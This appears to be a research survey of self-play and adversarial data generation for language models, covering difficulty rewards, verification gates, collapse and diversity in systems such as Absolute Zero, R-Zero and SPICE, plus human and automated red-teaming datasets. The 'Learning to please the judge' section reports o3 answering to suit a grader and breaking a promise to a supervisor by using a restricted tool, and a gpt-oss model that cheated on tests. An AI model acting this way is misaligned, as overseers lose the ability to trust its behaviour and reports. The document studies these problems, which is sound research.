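Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose a reward that peaks at one half:

1 − 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|,

where p̂ is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. It takes the place of the solve rate because R-Zero has no answer key.

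*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a third version of the reward to train a model that plants bugs in real software and then repairs them. The model earns −1 for planting a bug that fails the validity checks. For a valid bug, it earns −α if the solve rate s is 0 or 1, and 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise, where the penalty constant α is 0.8.

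| Reward | s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure attacker, 1 − s | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R-Zero, with agreement in place of s | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL, α = 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.1 | −0.62 | −0.8 |
| For comparison: variance, s(1 − s) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

The pure attacker's reward differs from Absolute Zero's only for tasks that the learner never solves, and changing that one value turns an attacker's reward into a teacher's.

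The self-play SWE-RL reward for a valid task is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so the two rank valid tasks identically. The negative values matter only in comparison with the −1 for an invalid bug. A valid bug that nobody can fix scores only slightly higher than an invalid one.

Both formulas seem to favor tasks with a solve rate just above zero. A generator cannot aim that low, however, because it has no control over how the attempts turn out. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the average reward in Absolute Zero is

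1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where the last term is the chance that every attempt fails and the reward drops to 0. This is highest at p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), which is about 0.26 for eight attempts and 0.06 for 64. Wei and colleagues, who make this argument for their own reward, put the optimum for eight attempts at around 0.2. The constant α has no effect on it. A developer who wants harder tasks from this type of reward should increase the number of attempts.

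The same holds for *π-Play* (2026), which gives its examiner a reward of (n − k)/(n − 1) when k of n attempts succeed, and zero when all or none do. This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by n/(n − 1).

R-Zero targets a solve rate of one half, where the variance peaks, while the others aim for harder tasks. The harder target loses little, since GRPO's σ is still 88 percent of its maximum at a solve rate of 0.26. It may even help, because a task that the learner solves a quarter of the time will take longer to become too easy.

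### Two training loops

Absolute Zero uses one model to generate and solve tasks, and a Python interpreter to check its work. Every task involves a program, an input and the output the program produces. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write the program from examples.

Training starts from one program that returns its input unchanged, and the model builds a small starting collection from it. In each round, the model looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and input that differ from them. Python runs the program to obtain the correct output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. For the third kind of task, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs for it along with a short description. The solver sees half of the resulting examples and writes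 a program, which the system tests on the other half.

The model then attempts each valid task several times. The solve rate determines the proposer's reward, and a correct answer earns the solver a reward of 1. A joint update trains both roles. Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, rather than with other attempts at the same question, as GRPO does. A task that the model never solves therefore still changes the weights, but it provides no correct answer to reinforce.

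The researchers tested the method on several open models, averaging each model's coding and mathematics scores. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 46.8. Most of the gain came from mathematics, which rose from 27.5 to 38.4 even though all the training tasks were programs. The coding version of the same model rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Larger models gained more. The coding models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters improved by about 6 and 13 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, improved by only 3 points. Some of its reasoning during training worried the researchers, including a passage that described an aim to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

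Absolute Zero's score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size in the comparison, which had been trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. But that model started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same starting point. Absolute Zero's lead therefore depended partly on starting from a model that was already good at code.

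R-Zero has no interpreter. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger and a Solver, and trains them in turn:

1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver, with its weights frozen, answers each one ten times. The Challenger trains for five GRPO steps on the agreement reward, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
2. The Challenger, now frozen, writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Only questions on which between three and seven answers match the label go into the training set.
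3. The Solver trains on this set for 15 GRPO steps and earns 1 for each answer that matches the label.
4. The next round begins with the improved Solver.

Agreement can be a poor estimate of the solve rate. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and the Solver answers 12 five times and gives five other wrong answers. The true solve rate is 0, but p̂ is 0.5 and the Challenger receives the full reward. If all ten answers were 12, p̂ would be 1 and the reward 0, as if the question were too easy. If all ten were different, p̂ would be 0.1, the lowest possible value, and the Challenger would still receive 0.2. The reward measures how unsure the Solver is, which reflects difficulty only when the most common answer is correct.

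After three rounds, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 48.6 to 53.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base, according to the main results table. The paper's text instead gives gains of 6.5 and 5.5 points. Two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained between 2 and 3 points. Qwen3-4B-Base also improved on three tests of general reasoning, from an average of 26.3 to 31.2. These scores are near the models' peak, because further rounds made the models worse.

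### How much the difficulty reward contributes

These gains come from whole systems, so they don't show how much the difficulty reward contributes. Zhao and colleagues tested this by not training the model as a proposer. The model still wrote tasks when prompted, but received no reward for their difficulty. The overall score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4, so four-fifths of the improvement remained. Wei and colleagues also found almost no benefit from including the solve rate in their reward.

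Other experiments found larger effects. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher after a single round of questions from a trained Challenger than after questions from an untrained one, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 points higher. *OpenSIR* (2025), another teacher-student system, reached higher accuracy and produced problems of much steadier difficulty when the teacher trained too.

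The results probably disagree because "untrained" means different things in them. In Absolute Zero and self-play SWE-RL, the generator and the solver share weights, so the generator changes as the solver learns, even without a difficulty reward. In R-Zero and OpenSIR, the untrained generator is a separate model that stays fixed while the solver improves. The difficulty reward seems to matter most when nothing else adapts the generator to the solver.

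Other parts of the system can matter as much. When Huang and colleagues removed the repetition penalty, the smaller Qwen model's average mathematics score fell by 3.3 points. Removing the filter on agreement lowered its mathematics score by 1.7 points and its general reasoning score by 4.5. The filter also discards badly worded questions, so not all of that loss is due to difficulty.

A reward for intermediate difficulty may also fail to produce it. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a modified R-Zero for five rounds in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. Between the first and second rounds, the average difficulty score of the proposer's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the larger one. The filter's upper limit was 0.7, so both second-round averages were above the range the reward was supposed to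 favor.

Even a perfectly calibrated solve rate doesn't show why the learner fails. Wei and colleagues describe a challenger that writes a software test which passes or fails at random. The challenger can set the odds of passing to whatever earns it the most reward, and the solver can't improve them. At a solve rate of one half, the outcomes have the greatest possible variance, but the solver can't learn anything from them.

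Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for aiming at one half, but it is inconclusive. It rests on a result that the KL divergence between the current solver and the best possible one is at least p̂(1 − p̂)/(2β²), where β is the strength of the regularization. This lower bound guarantees some room for improvement at intermediate difficulty, but the room could be just as large at other difficulties.

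*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the solve rate with a more direct estimate of a task's value. It calculates the directions in which training on the task and training on a set of reference problems would each move the solver's weights. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The size of the update doesn't affect the reward, because a large update may not move the solver any closer to the skills that developers want. For proofs, the reference problems can be theorems that the solver has already proved. For coding, they are a fixed outside set with known solutions, so the method is less independent of human data than Absolute Zero was designed to be.

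## Checking generated tasks, and why self-play stalls or collapses

A reward for intermediate difficulty works as intended only if each task has an answer and the recorded answer is correct. If the recorded answer is wrong, GRPO reinforces the mistake. Suppose one of a learner's eight attempts matches a wrong answer key. That attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, even if all seven are correct. The solve rate of one in eight also makes the question look usefully hard, so Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer a reward of 0.875, the highest possible with eight attempts.

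A validity gate has to stop such tasks before training, and it is only as reliable as the check it uses. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the available checks, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. It finds that self-improvement has progressed furthest where the checks are strongest.

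### What each check can establish

Safety training usually relies on the weaker checks. A harm classifier works for open-ended text, which has no answer key, but an attacker can learn to exploit its mistakes. A pairwise judge reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, as in AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender together. A judge that is too strict with every reply can still rank two of them correctly, but it will also pick a winner when both are harmful. Neither check can verify the answer to a mathematics problem unless the model doing the checking can solve it.

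R-Zero labels its questions by majority vote. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of correct labels fell from 79 to 63 percent during training. In their modified R-Zero, Dineen and colleagues trained the solver on the proposer's own answers instead. Depending on the setup, 56 to 81 percent of these answers were correct in the first round, but only 32 to 39 percent were correct in the last.

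Absolute Zero runs the code in each generated task to get the correct answer. This shows what a program does, but not whether predicting its output is useful practice. Other tasks need more elaborate checks. For example, a planted software bug must make previously passing tests fail.

In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes each optimization problem as a mathematical formulation, a program and a story. The system first verifies the problem, then measures its difficulty by giving the solver only the story and eight attempts to reconstruct the formulation and program. It drops problems that the solver gets right in all eight attempts or in none.

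A proposer can also learn to pass the checks on its tasks. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) filters proposals by requiring a task description, a checklist with no repeated subtasks, and evidence that the proposer encountered the applications or objects mentioned in the task. The share of proposals that passed rose from about 45 to 80 percent during training. This increase is useful if the rules capture what makes a good task, which the pass rate does not measure.

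### Answers drawn from documents

SPICE, developed at Meta, extends self-play to subjects where answers can't be checked by running code. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The solver must answer without seeing the passage.

One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question that asked only for the Moon's diameter. Later it generated a problem about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The problem gave the sizes of the moon and star and the distance to the moon, and the solver had to use proportions to find the distance to the star.

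SPICE accepts any question that has the right format and can be parsed by its software, without separately checking that the answer follows from the question. In one example, the stored answer was 149.6 million kilometers, the distance in the passage, but the numbers in the question give about 149.7 million. The difference did no harm because the question was multiple choice. If the question had required an exact number, a correct calculation would have been marked wrong.

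Liu, Jin and colleagues found that SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eleven mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9, while R-Zero reached 39.5 and Absolute Zero 40.7. SPICE raised the 8-billion-parameter version from 43.0 to 48.7, about two points more than either rival. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so the documents accounted for roughly two-fifths of the gain. The documents supply new subject matter as well as answers, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

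### The gate and the reward, tested separately

When self-play collapses, researchers usually try to repair the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gate, which decides what enters the training pool, matters more than the reward by varying each separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write short Python programs and predict their output. With the gate on, a program entered the pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response the software could parse went in.

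The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with the other answers in its group. Under the agreement reward, an answer that appeared 12 times in a group of 16 earned 12/16. The proposer earned 1 − s, the pure attacker's reward, where s is the solve rate measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

A repeat of the experiment used a toy language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression evaluates to a single integer. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

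| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
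| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

All three Python runs with the gate on learned, even when neither reward used the true output. The researchers did not run the fourth combination with the gate on. All four runs with the gate off ended far below where they had started.

The agreement reward fails because the solver can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer 16 times, whether or not it is correct. Ambiguous programs make this easier, so bad data can receive a higher reward than good data. Within about 200 steps, the agreement reward was close to 1 while true accuracy was close to 0. By then all the answers received the same reward, so GRPO had no reward differences to use to correct the error.

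Rewarding true outputs failed for a different reason. Without a gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, decimal formatting or side effects. The recorded output was only one of several possible results, so the solver learned little from the reward.

The toy language rules out such programs, and without a gate, the solvers with truth-based rewards stayed near their starting accuracy there. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is sufficient on its own therefore holds for Python but not for every environment. Each toy-language score comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about four percentage points. The 58 percent without a gate is therefore hard to distinguish from the 60 percent with one.

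The most surprising result is that, with the gate off and a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs than when it relied on the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer with access to true outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more quickly, but the solver's reward doesn't push those answers toward the right one. The evidence is a comparison of two runs that both ended near zero. In the toy language, the run whose proposer had access to true outputs ended higher, at 38 percent compared with 18.

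In the setup where neither reward used the true output, the researchers also loosened the check gradually, letting in a fixed share of the programs that failed it. At 5 percent, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Test accuracy was still 65.1 percent when 20 percent of the failing programs were let in, but it was 0.4 percent when 40 percent were. With 40 percent let in, a broader average that included other kinds of problems was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

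A leak that began partway through training seemed to do more damage than one present from the start. One run used a strict gate for 150 steps, then began admitting 5 percent of the rejected programs. It reached only 48.1 percent at step 500, compared with 68.6 percent for a run that stayed strict and 66.8 percent for a run with the same leak throughout. The results of the two leaky runs are hard to reconcile, and chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap.

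Self-play is probably more sensitive to bad data than training on a fixed set of tasks. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a model learned almost as well when up to 15 percent of the verifier's labels were wrong. But in self-play, bad tasks also influence what the proposer writes next, so errors can multiply.

Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving at about step 440. It had learned quickly from new problems for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old ones. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mainly because the rest were no longer at a useful level of difficulty.

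### Many questions, few skills

Even with a perfect verifier, a proposer can fill the pool with valid tasks that teach little. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every proof. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one.

When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, over 80 percent of its theorems ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the originals. The solver received more theorems it could prove, but they did not help it prove the originals. Bailey and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a score from a frozen copy of the model, which judged whether each new theorem was relevant and clearly stated. This kept the theorems close to normal and raised the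 projected final share of originals proved from 65.5 to 67.1 percent. The gain of 1.6 points is small, only slightly above the 1.1 points below which the researchers treat differences with caution.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general explanation of such stalls. They consider the model P, within fixed limits on size and computing time, that gives the shortest description of the training data X:

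length of P + average of log(1/P(X)).

The first term measures the patterns the model can capture, which they call learnable information, and the second measures what still looks random to it. Programs that return their input unchanged, which Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write, add little to either term. Random digits add only to the second. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a loop without outside information will eventually run out of patterns to learn, which is consistent with SPICE's benefit from documents.

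Repetition is hard to detect from the wording of questions. Suppose one question describes chickens and rabbits with 20 heads and 56 legs, and another describes 20 motorcycles and cars with 56 wheels. The two share few words, but both reduce to x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 56, so a solver practices the same method twice. R-Zero's repetition penalty, which counts shared word sequences within a batch, misses this pair. It also misses a question repeated from an earlier round.

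Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during training while the actual repetition rose. GPT-4o judged 71 percent of R-Zero's questions equivalent to earlier ones at first and 84 percent later. To measure repeated skills, Li and colleagues have a coding model translate each question into a short program with generic variable names. They then compare embeddings of the programs, including those from previous rounds, and subtract a further penalty from the proposer's reward:

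½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25).

The first part discourages copies of any one old question, and the second discourages questions similar to most of the collection. The solver also keeps training on some old questions so that it does not forget them.

After five rounds, R-Diverse reached an average mathematics score of 52.6 with Qwen3-4B-Base, 3.5 points above R-Zero's best. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached 56.5, a lead of 1.8 points. At three rounds the leads were only 1.6 and 0.7 points. Much of the advantage therefore comes from continuing to improve in later rounds, whereas R-Zero's smaller model fell from 49.1 to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost back to its score before training. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1.

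Dineen and colleagues found that the proposer stagnated between the first and second rounds, when the randomness of its output, the effective number of question types and the estimated learnable information all stopped changing. Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout, so it could not be used to detect the stagnation.

Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15 or 25 percent of the proposer's tokens, apart from those it needs for formatting. The blocked set changes with every batch, so no single template stays available. With the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking 25 percent raised the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 point with 15 percent blocked and lost 1.8 points with 25 percent blocked.

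These averages come from three runs and are noisy. The largest gain at the larger size was 10.9 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, where the baseline had a standard error of 7.7. But dropout also did better in a second experiment, in which the researchers trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model only on questions whose answers a stronger model had confirmed. The model averaged 41.3 with questions from the dropout run and 38.2 with questions from the baseline.

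Vocabulary dropout does not solve the problem of wrong answers. In the last round with the larger model, the baseline produced 510 questions of suitable difficulty, of which 163 (32 percent) had correct answers. Dropout produced 1,408 such questions and about twice as many with correct answers (325), but their share fell to 23 percent.

### Whether self-play adds new ability

A higher benchmark score may mean that a model can solve new problems, or only that it more reliably solves problems that it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to distinguish these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

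pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Training can make a model more reliable on average while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10 percent of attempts, and after training it solves one in 90 percent of attempts and the other never. Its average pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

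*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared models trained using Absolute Zero with their base models, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, on coding and competition mathematics. The self-play models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models did better when k was large. The experiment therefore shows little sign that self-play added new abilities. It also does not establish that self-play destroyed old ones, because the loss at large k was not statistically significant.

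Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Absolute Zero learns only from answers that the model itself produces, so training cannot reinforce a correct answer that has probability zero. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. For such cases, they show that a single update can multiply the total probability of very unlikely answers only by a limited factor. These increases can compound over a long run, and practice on one problem can change the answers to another, so the argument does not rule out improvement on problems that the base model would almost never solve.

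The longer runs by Bailey and colleagues suggest that such improvement is possible. Their system solved nearly 10 percent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it generated twice as many proofs. It also outperformed drawing more attempts without training. Their 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The smaller model had trained on these theorems over millions of attempts, so this does not show that it is the better prover in general.

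### Learning to please the judge

Training against a judge may also teach a model to predict what the judge will reward and aim for that instead of doing the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. In one of their tests, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training answered 4.

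The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its answers. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented articles and memos according to which the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is

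rate of the style when the grader rewards it − rate of the style when users prefer it.

If the first copy uses the style in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favor. The grader's preference must conflict with what users want, because a model told only about the grader might assume users want the same thing and adopt the style to help them. To test the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

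The gap in favor of the grader tended to grow across versions of o3 as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other parties changed less. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then find that it needs the tool to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent.

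The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it less honest. Its behavior changed only when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, so its honesty in that condition may depend on expecting a grade.

A poor judge could make this worse. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. These experiments covered coding tasks and did not involve attacker models, so extending the results to a defender that trains against a harm judge is an inference. But the same difficulty would arise there, since a defender that refuses dangerous requests because it expects a judge to score the reply earns the same reward as one that would refuse anyway. While the judge's verdicts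 match what the developers want, training does not favor one defender over the other, and a safety test that uses the same judge would not reveal the difference.

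## Attackers as producers of fixed training sets

A developer can run an attacker once, save the failures it finds, and fine-tune the defender on them with correct answers attached. People can inspect and repair the saved examples before anyone trains on them. This approach can avoid the collapse that sometimes occurs in self-play, where the generator and the learner change together, so one batch of bad tasks affects the next.

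In the basic version, the attacker writes questions and records an answer to each. The defender then answers the same questions, and the developer keeps those on which the two answers differ. The developer checks these questions, removes near-duplicates and fine-tunes the defender on the rest. Each filtering step shrinks the set, and keeping only the disagreements also raises the share of questions that the attacker answered incorrectly.

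In a hypothetical example, an attacker writes 10,000 questions and records a wrong answer for 5 percent of them. The defender correctly answers 90 percent of the 9,500 questions whose recorded answers are right, which leaves 950 real failures. Its answers also differ from all 500 wrong recorded answers, so those questions look like failures too. Wrong recorded answers therefore make up 34 percent of the 1,450 apparent failures, compared with 5 percent of the original questions.

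Suppose a checker then catches 80 percent of the faulty questions but also rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. That leaves 855 sound questions and 100 faulty ones. If 40 percent of these are near copies and are removed, the developer ends up with 573 examples from the original 10,000, and about one in ten would train the model on a mistake.

As the defender improves, the attacker's errors make up a larger share of the apparent failures. If the defender correctly answers 98 percent of the sound questions, the same attacker finds only 190 real failures, and 72 percent of the apparent failures are the attacker's errors.

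### Attacks written by people

Before language models could write good questions, researchers paid people to attack models. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used natural language inference. A worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a statement that the passage supported, contradicted or left open, depending on the label. When the model chose the wrong label, two other people checked the example, and a third settled any disagreement. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new model on the data collected so far.

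The models disagreed with the writers' labels on 18.54 percent of the statements, but the checkers confirmed real errors on only 9.52 percent of all statements. The share of disagreements confirmed as errors fell from 62 percent in the first round to 49 percent in the third, when the models were stronger. The invented calculation predicts a change in this direction.

Nie and colleagues then replaced part of an ordinary training set with adversarial examples, without changing its total size. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a text-classifying model from Facebook, rose from 48.0 to 73.3 percent on first-round problems, from 24.8 to 42.4 percent on the second round and from 31.1 to 40.5 percent on the third. Its accuracy on two ordinary collections changed by at most 0.1 points.

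Some of the gain on the later rounds may have little to do with reasoning. With all the data combined, RoBERTa scored 48.9 percent on the second round and 44.4 on the third. A version given only the statements, without the passages, scored 46.3 and 42.8, well above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues take the small difference as a sign of how hard the later problems are, but it also means that a model can reach most of the same accuracy by learning how the workers phrase their statements.

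*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to reading comprehension, producing a dataset now called AdversarialQA. Workers read a passage and kept asking questions until the model picked the wrong phrase as the answer. They produced 10,000 training questions against each of three increasingly strong models (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa).

Some of these failures were specific to one training run. A second copy of BERT, trained on the same data from a different random start, correctly answered 19 percent of the test questions that the first copy had failed.

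Bartolo and colleagues scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table shows RoBERTa's scores on questions that people wrote to defeat it and on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary | 22.1 | 82.8 |
| 10,000 adversarial | 41.0 | 72.1 |
| About 87,600 ordinary | 26.7 | 86.3 |
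| About 87,600 ordinary and 10,000 adversarial | 45.9 | 86.5 |

Training on adversarial questions alone lowered scores on the ordinary test by more than ten points. Mixing these questions into a large ordinary training set eliminated that drop while preserving the improvement on adversarial questions.

### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

The ordinary and adversarial questions in these studies came from different projects, with different workers and instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed that difference in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to write one kind or the other. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote questions about the same passages with no model present.

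The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each: one with only questions that had fooled BERT, one with a random sample of all the questions people wrote while trying to fool it, and one with ordinary questions. The table averages the published scores for RoBERTa, counting only answers that exactly match the correct one. It leaves out one of the twelve general test sets, DROP, because its creators also wrote their questions against a model.

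| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | Eleven other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.3 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful or not | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 45.7 |

Training on all the attempts to fool the model produced the full gain on adversarial tests. Keeping only the successful attempts did not increase that gain and lowered scores on other tests by nearly five points.

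Wrong answers are one likely reason, since the researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked. Nie and colleagues likewise found that confirmed failures were much more useful for training than unconfirmed ones. The successful questions also covered a narrower range. In samples of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the questions that people wrote to fool BERT and 50 of those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at dates, so keeping only the questions it got wrong removed most of the practice with them.

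### A generator trained on human attacks

In Adversarial NLI, people took nearly five minutes on average to produce each confirmed failure. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and colleagues trained a language model to write questions in place of people. One model picked out possible answers in a passage, and a second, trained on questions from SQuAD and AdversarialQA, wrote a question for each.

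The team checked 30 questions from each version of the generator by hand. The version trained on both kinds of question produced 93 percent valid questions. The share was lower, at 77 percent, for the version trained only on adversarial questions, mostly because its harder questions often no longer fitted the intended answer.

Six copies of a question-answering model answered every question, and their answers were used to clean the data. A strict rule kept only the questions that all six answered as intended, which cut the set from about 567,000 to 250,000. A looser rule kept the intended answer if at least five copies gave it, replaced it if at least two copies agreed on another answer, and discarded the remaining questions. This left 529,000 questions. A model trained on them scored 44.6 on the hardest adversarial test, compared with 40.3 under the strict rule and 32.8 with no cleaning.

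Both rules work against the purpose of an attack. The strict one discards every question that any copy fails, and the gentler one can mislabel a question if the copies make the same mistake. The generator also had no access to the defender's answers. It imitated questions that older models had answered incorrectly, so the final set is more like a large supply of hard-looking questions than a list of the defender's failures.

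The generated questions were still useful. The final model trained on 314,811 of them and then on the human questions. It scored 2.1 to 4.9 points higher on the three adversarial tests than a model trained on the human questions alone. People trying to fool the models in live conversation succeeded 8.8 percent of the time against the final model and 17.6 percent of the time against the one trained only on human questions. Adding another 1.5 million generated questions, from new passages, raised people's success rate from 8.8 to 12.3 percent.

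Training on the generated questions improved results on nine of twelve ordinary test datasets. However, the comparison model had no extra questions, so extra questions of any kind might have helped as much. In a smaller experiment with training sets of equal size, data from a generator trained only on adversarial questions led to scores 11 points higher than an ordinary generator's data on the hardest adversarial test, but 2.5 points lower on SQuAD. Data from a generator trained on both adversarial and ordinary questions led to higher scores than the ordinary generator's data on both tests.

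### AutoDetect and the value of targeting

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used red-teaming's division of labor to look for language models' weaknesses in instruction following, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 played three roles. The Examiner divided each subject into topics, and the Questioner wrote five questions on each topic, then ten more, guided by which earlier ones the tested model had answered poorly. The Assessor studied the failures and proposed new topics. GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer to each question and scored the model's answer out of ten, and a score of three or less counted as a failure.

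The average failure rate across the three subjects was 69.0 percent for Meta's Llama2-7b-Chat, 36.1 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo and 21.5 percent for Llama3-70b-Instruct. Human reviewers checked 150 examples and judged 98.0 percent of the questions reasonable but only 87.3 percent of the reference answers correct, so roughly one training example in eight may have contained an error.

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 of these examples helped every model tested. Llama2-7b-Chat rose from 18.9 to 25.9 percent on GSM8k, a benchmark of school math problems. Llama3-70b-Instruct, which already scored 92.2 percent on GSM8k, gained 0.2 points there and 4.6 points on the harder MATH benchmark.

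Cheng and colleagues compared their data with data from three other methods under the same training settings. Self-Instruct generates varied tasks without looking for failures. OPRO repeatedly refines prompts, here to find ones that the model fails. PAIR is a jailbreaking method that the researchers adapted to ordinary tasks. The table shows how often Llama2-7b-Chat failed each method's questions and how it scored on separate benchmarks after training on them.

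| Source of data | Failures, instructions | IFEval score | Failures, coding | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 32.3 | – | 13.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 20.4% | 35.7 | 38.7% | 14.6 |
| OPRO | 72.9% | 34.8 | 95.1% | 14.0 |
| PAIR | 62.3% | 37.2 | 83.3% | 15.2 |
| AutoDetect | 56.8% | 42.5 | 92.4% | 18.7 |

OPRO found the most failures in both subjects, yet its data was less useful than untargeted data. According to Cheng and colleagues, OPRO and PAIR kept exploiting a few weaknesses, while the Examiner's list of topics spread AutoDetect's questions more evenly. Attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful the attacks are as training data.

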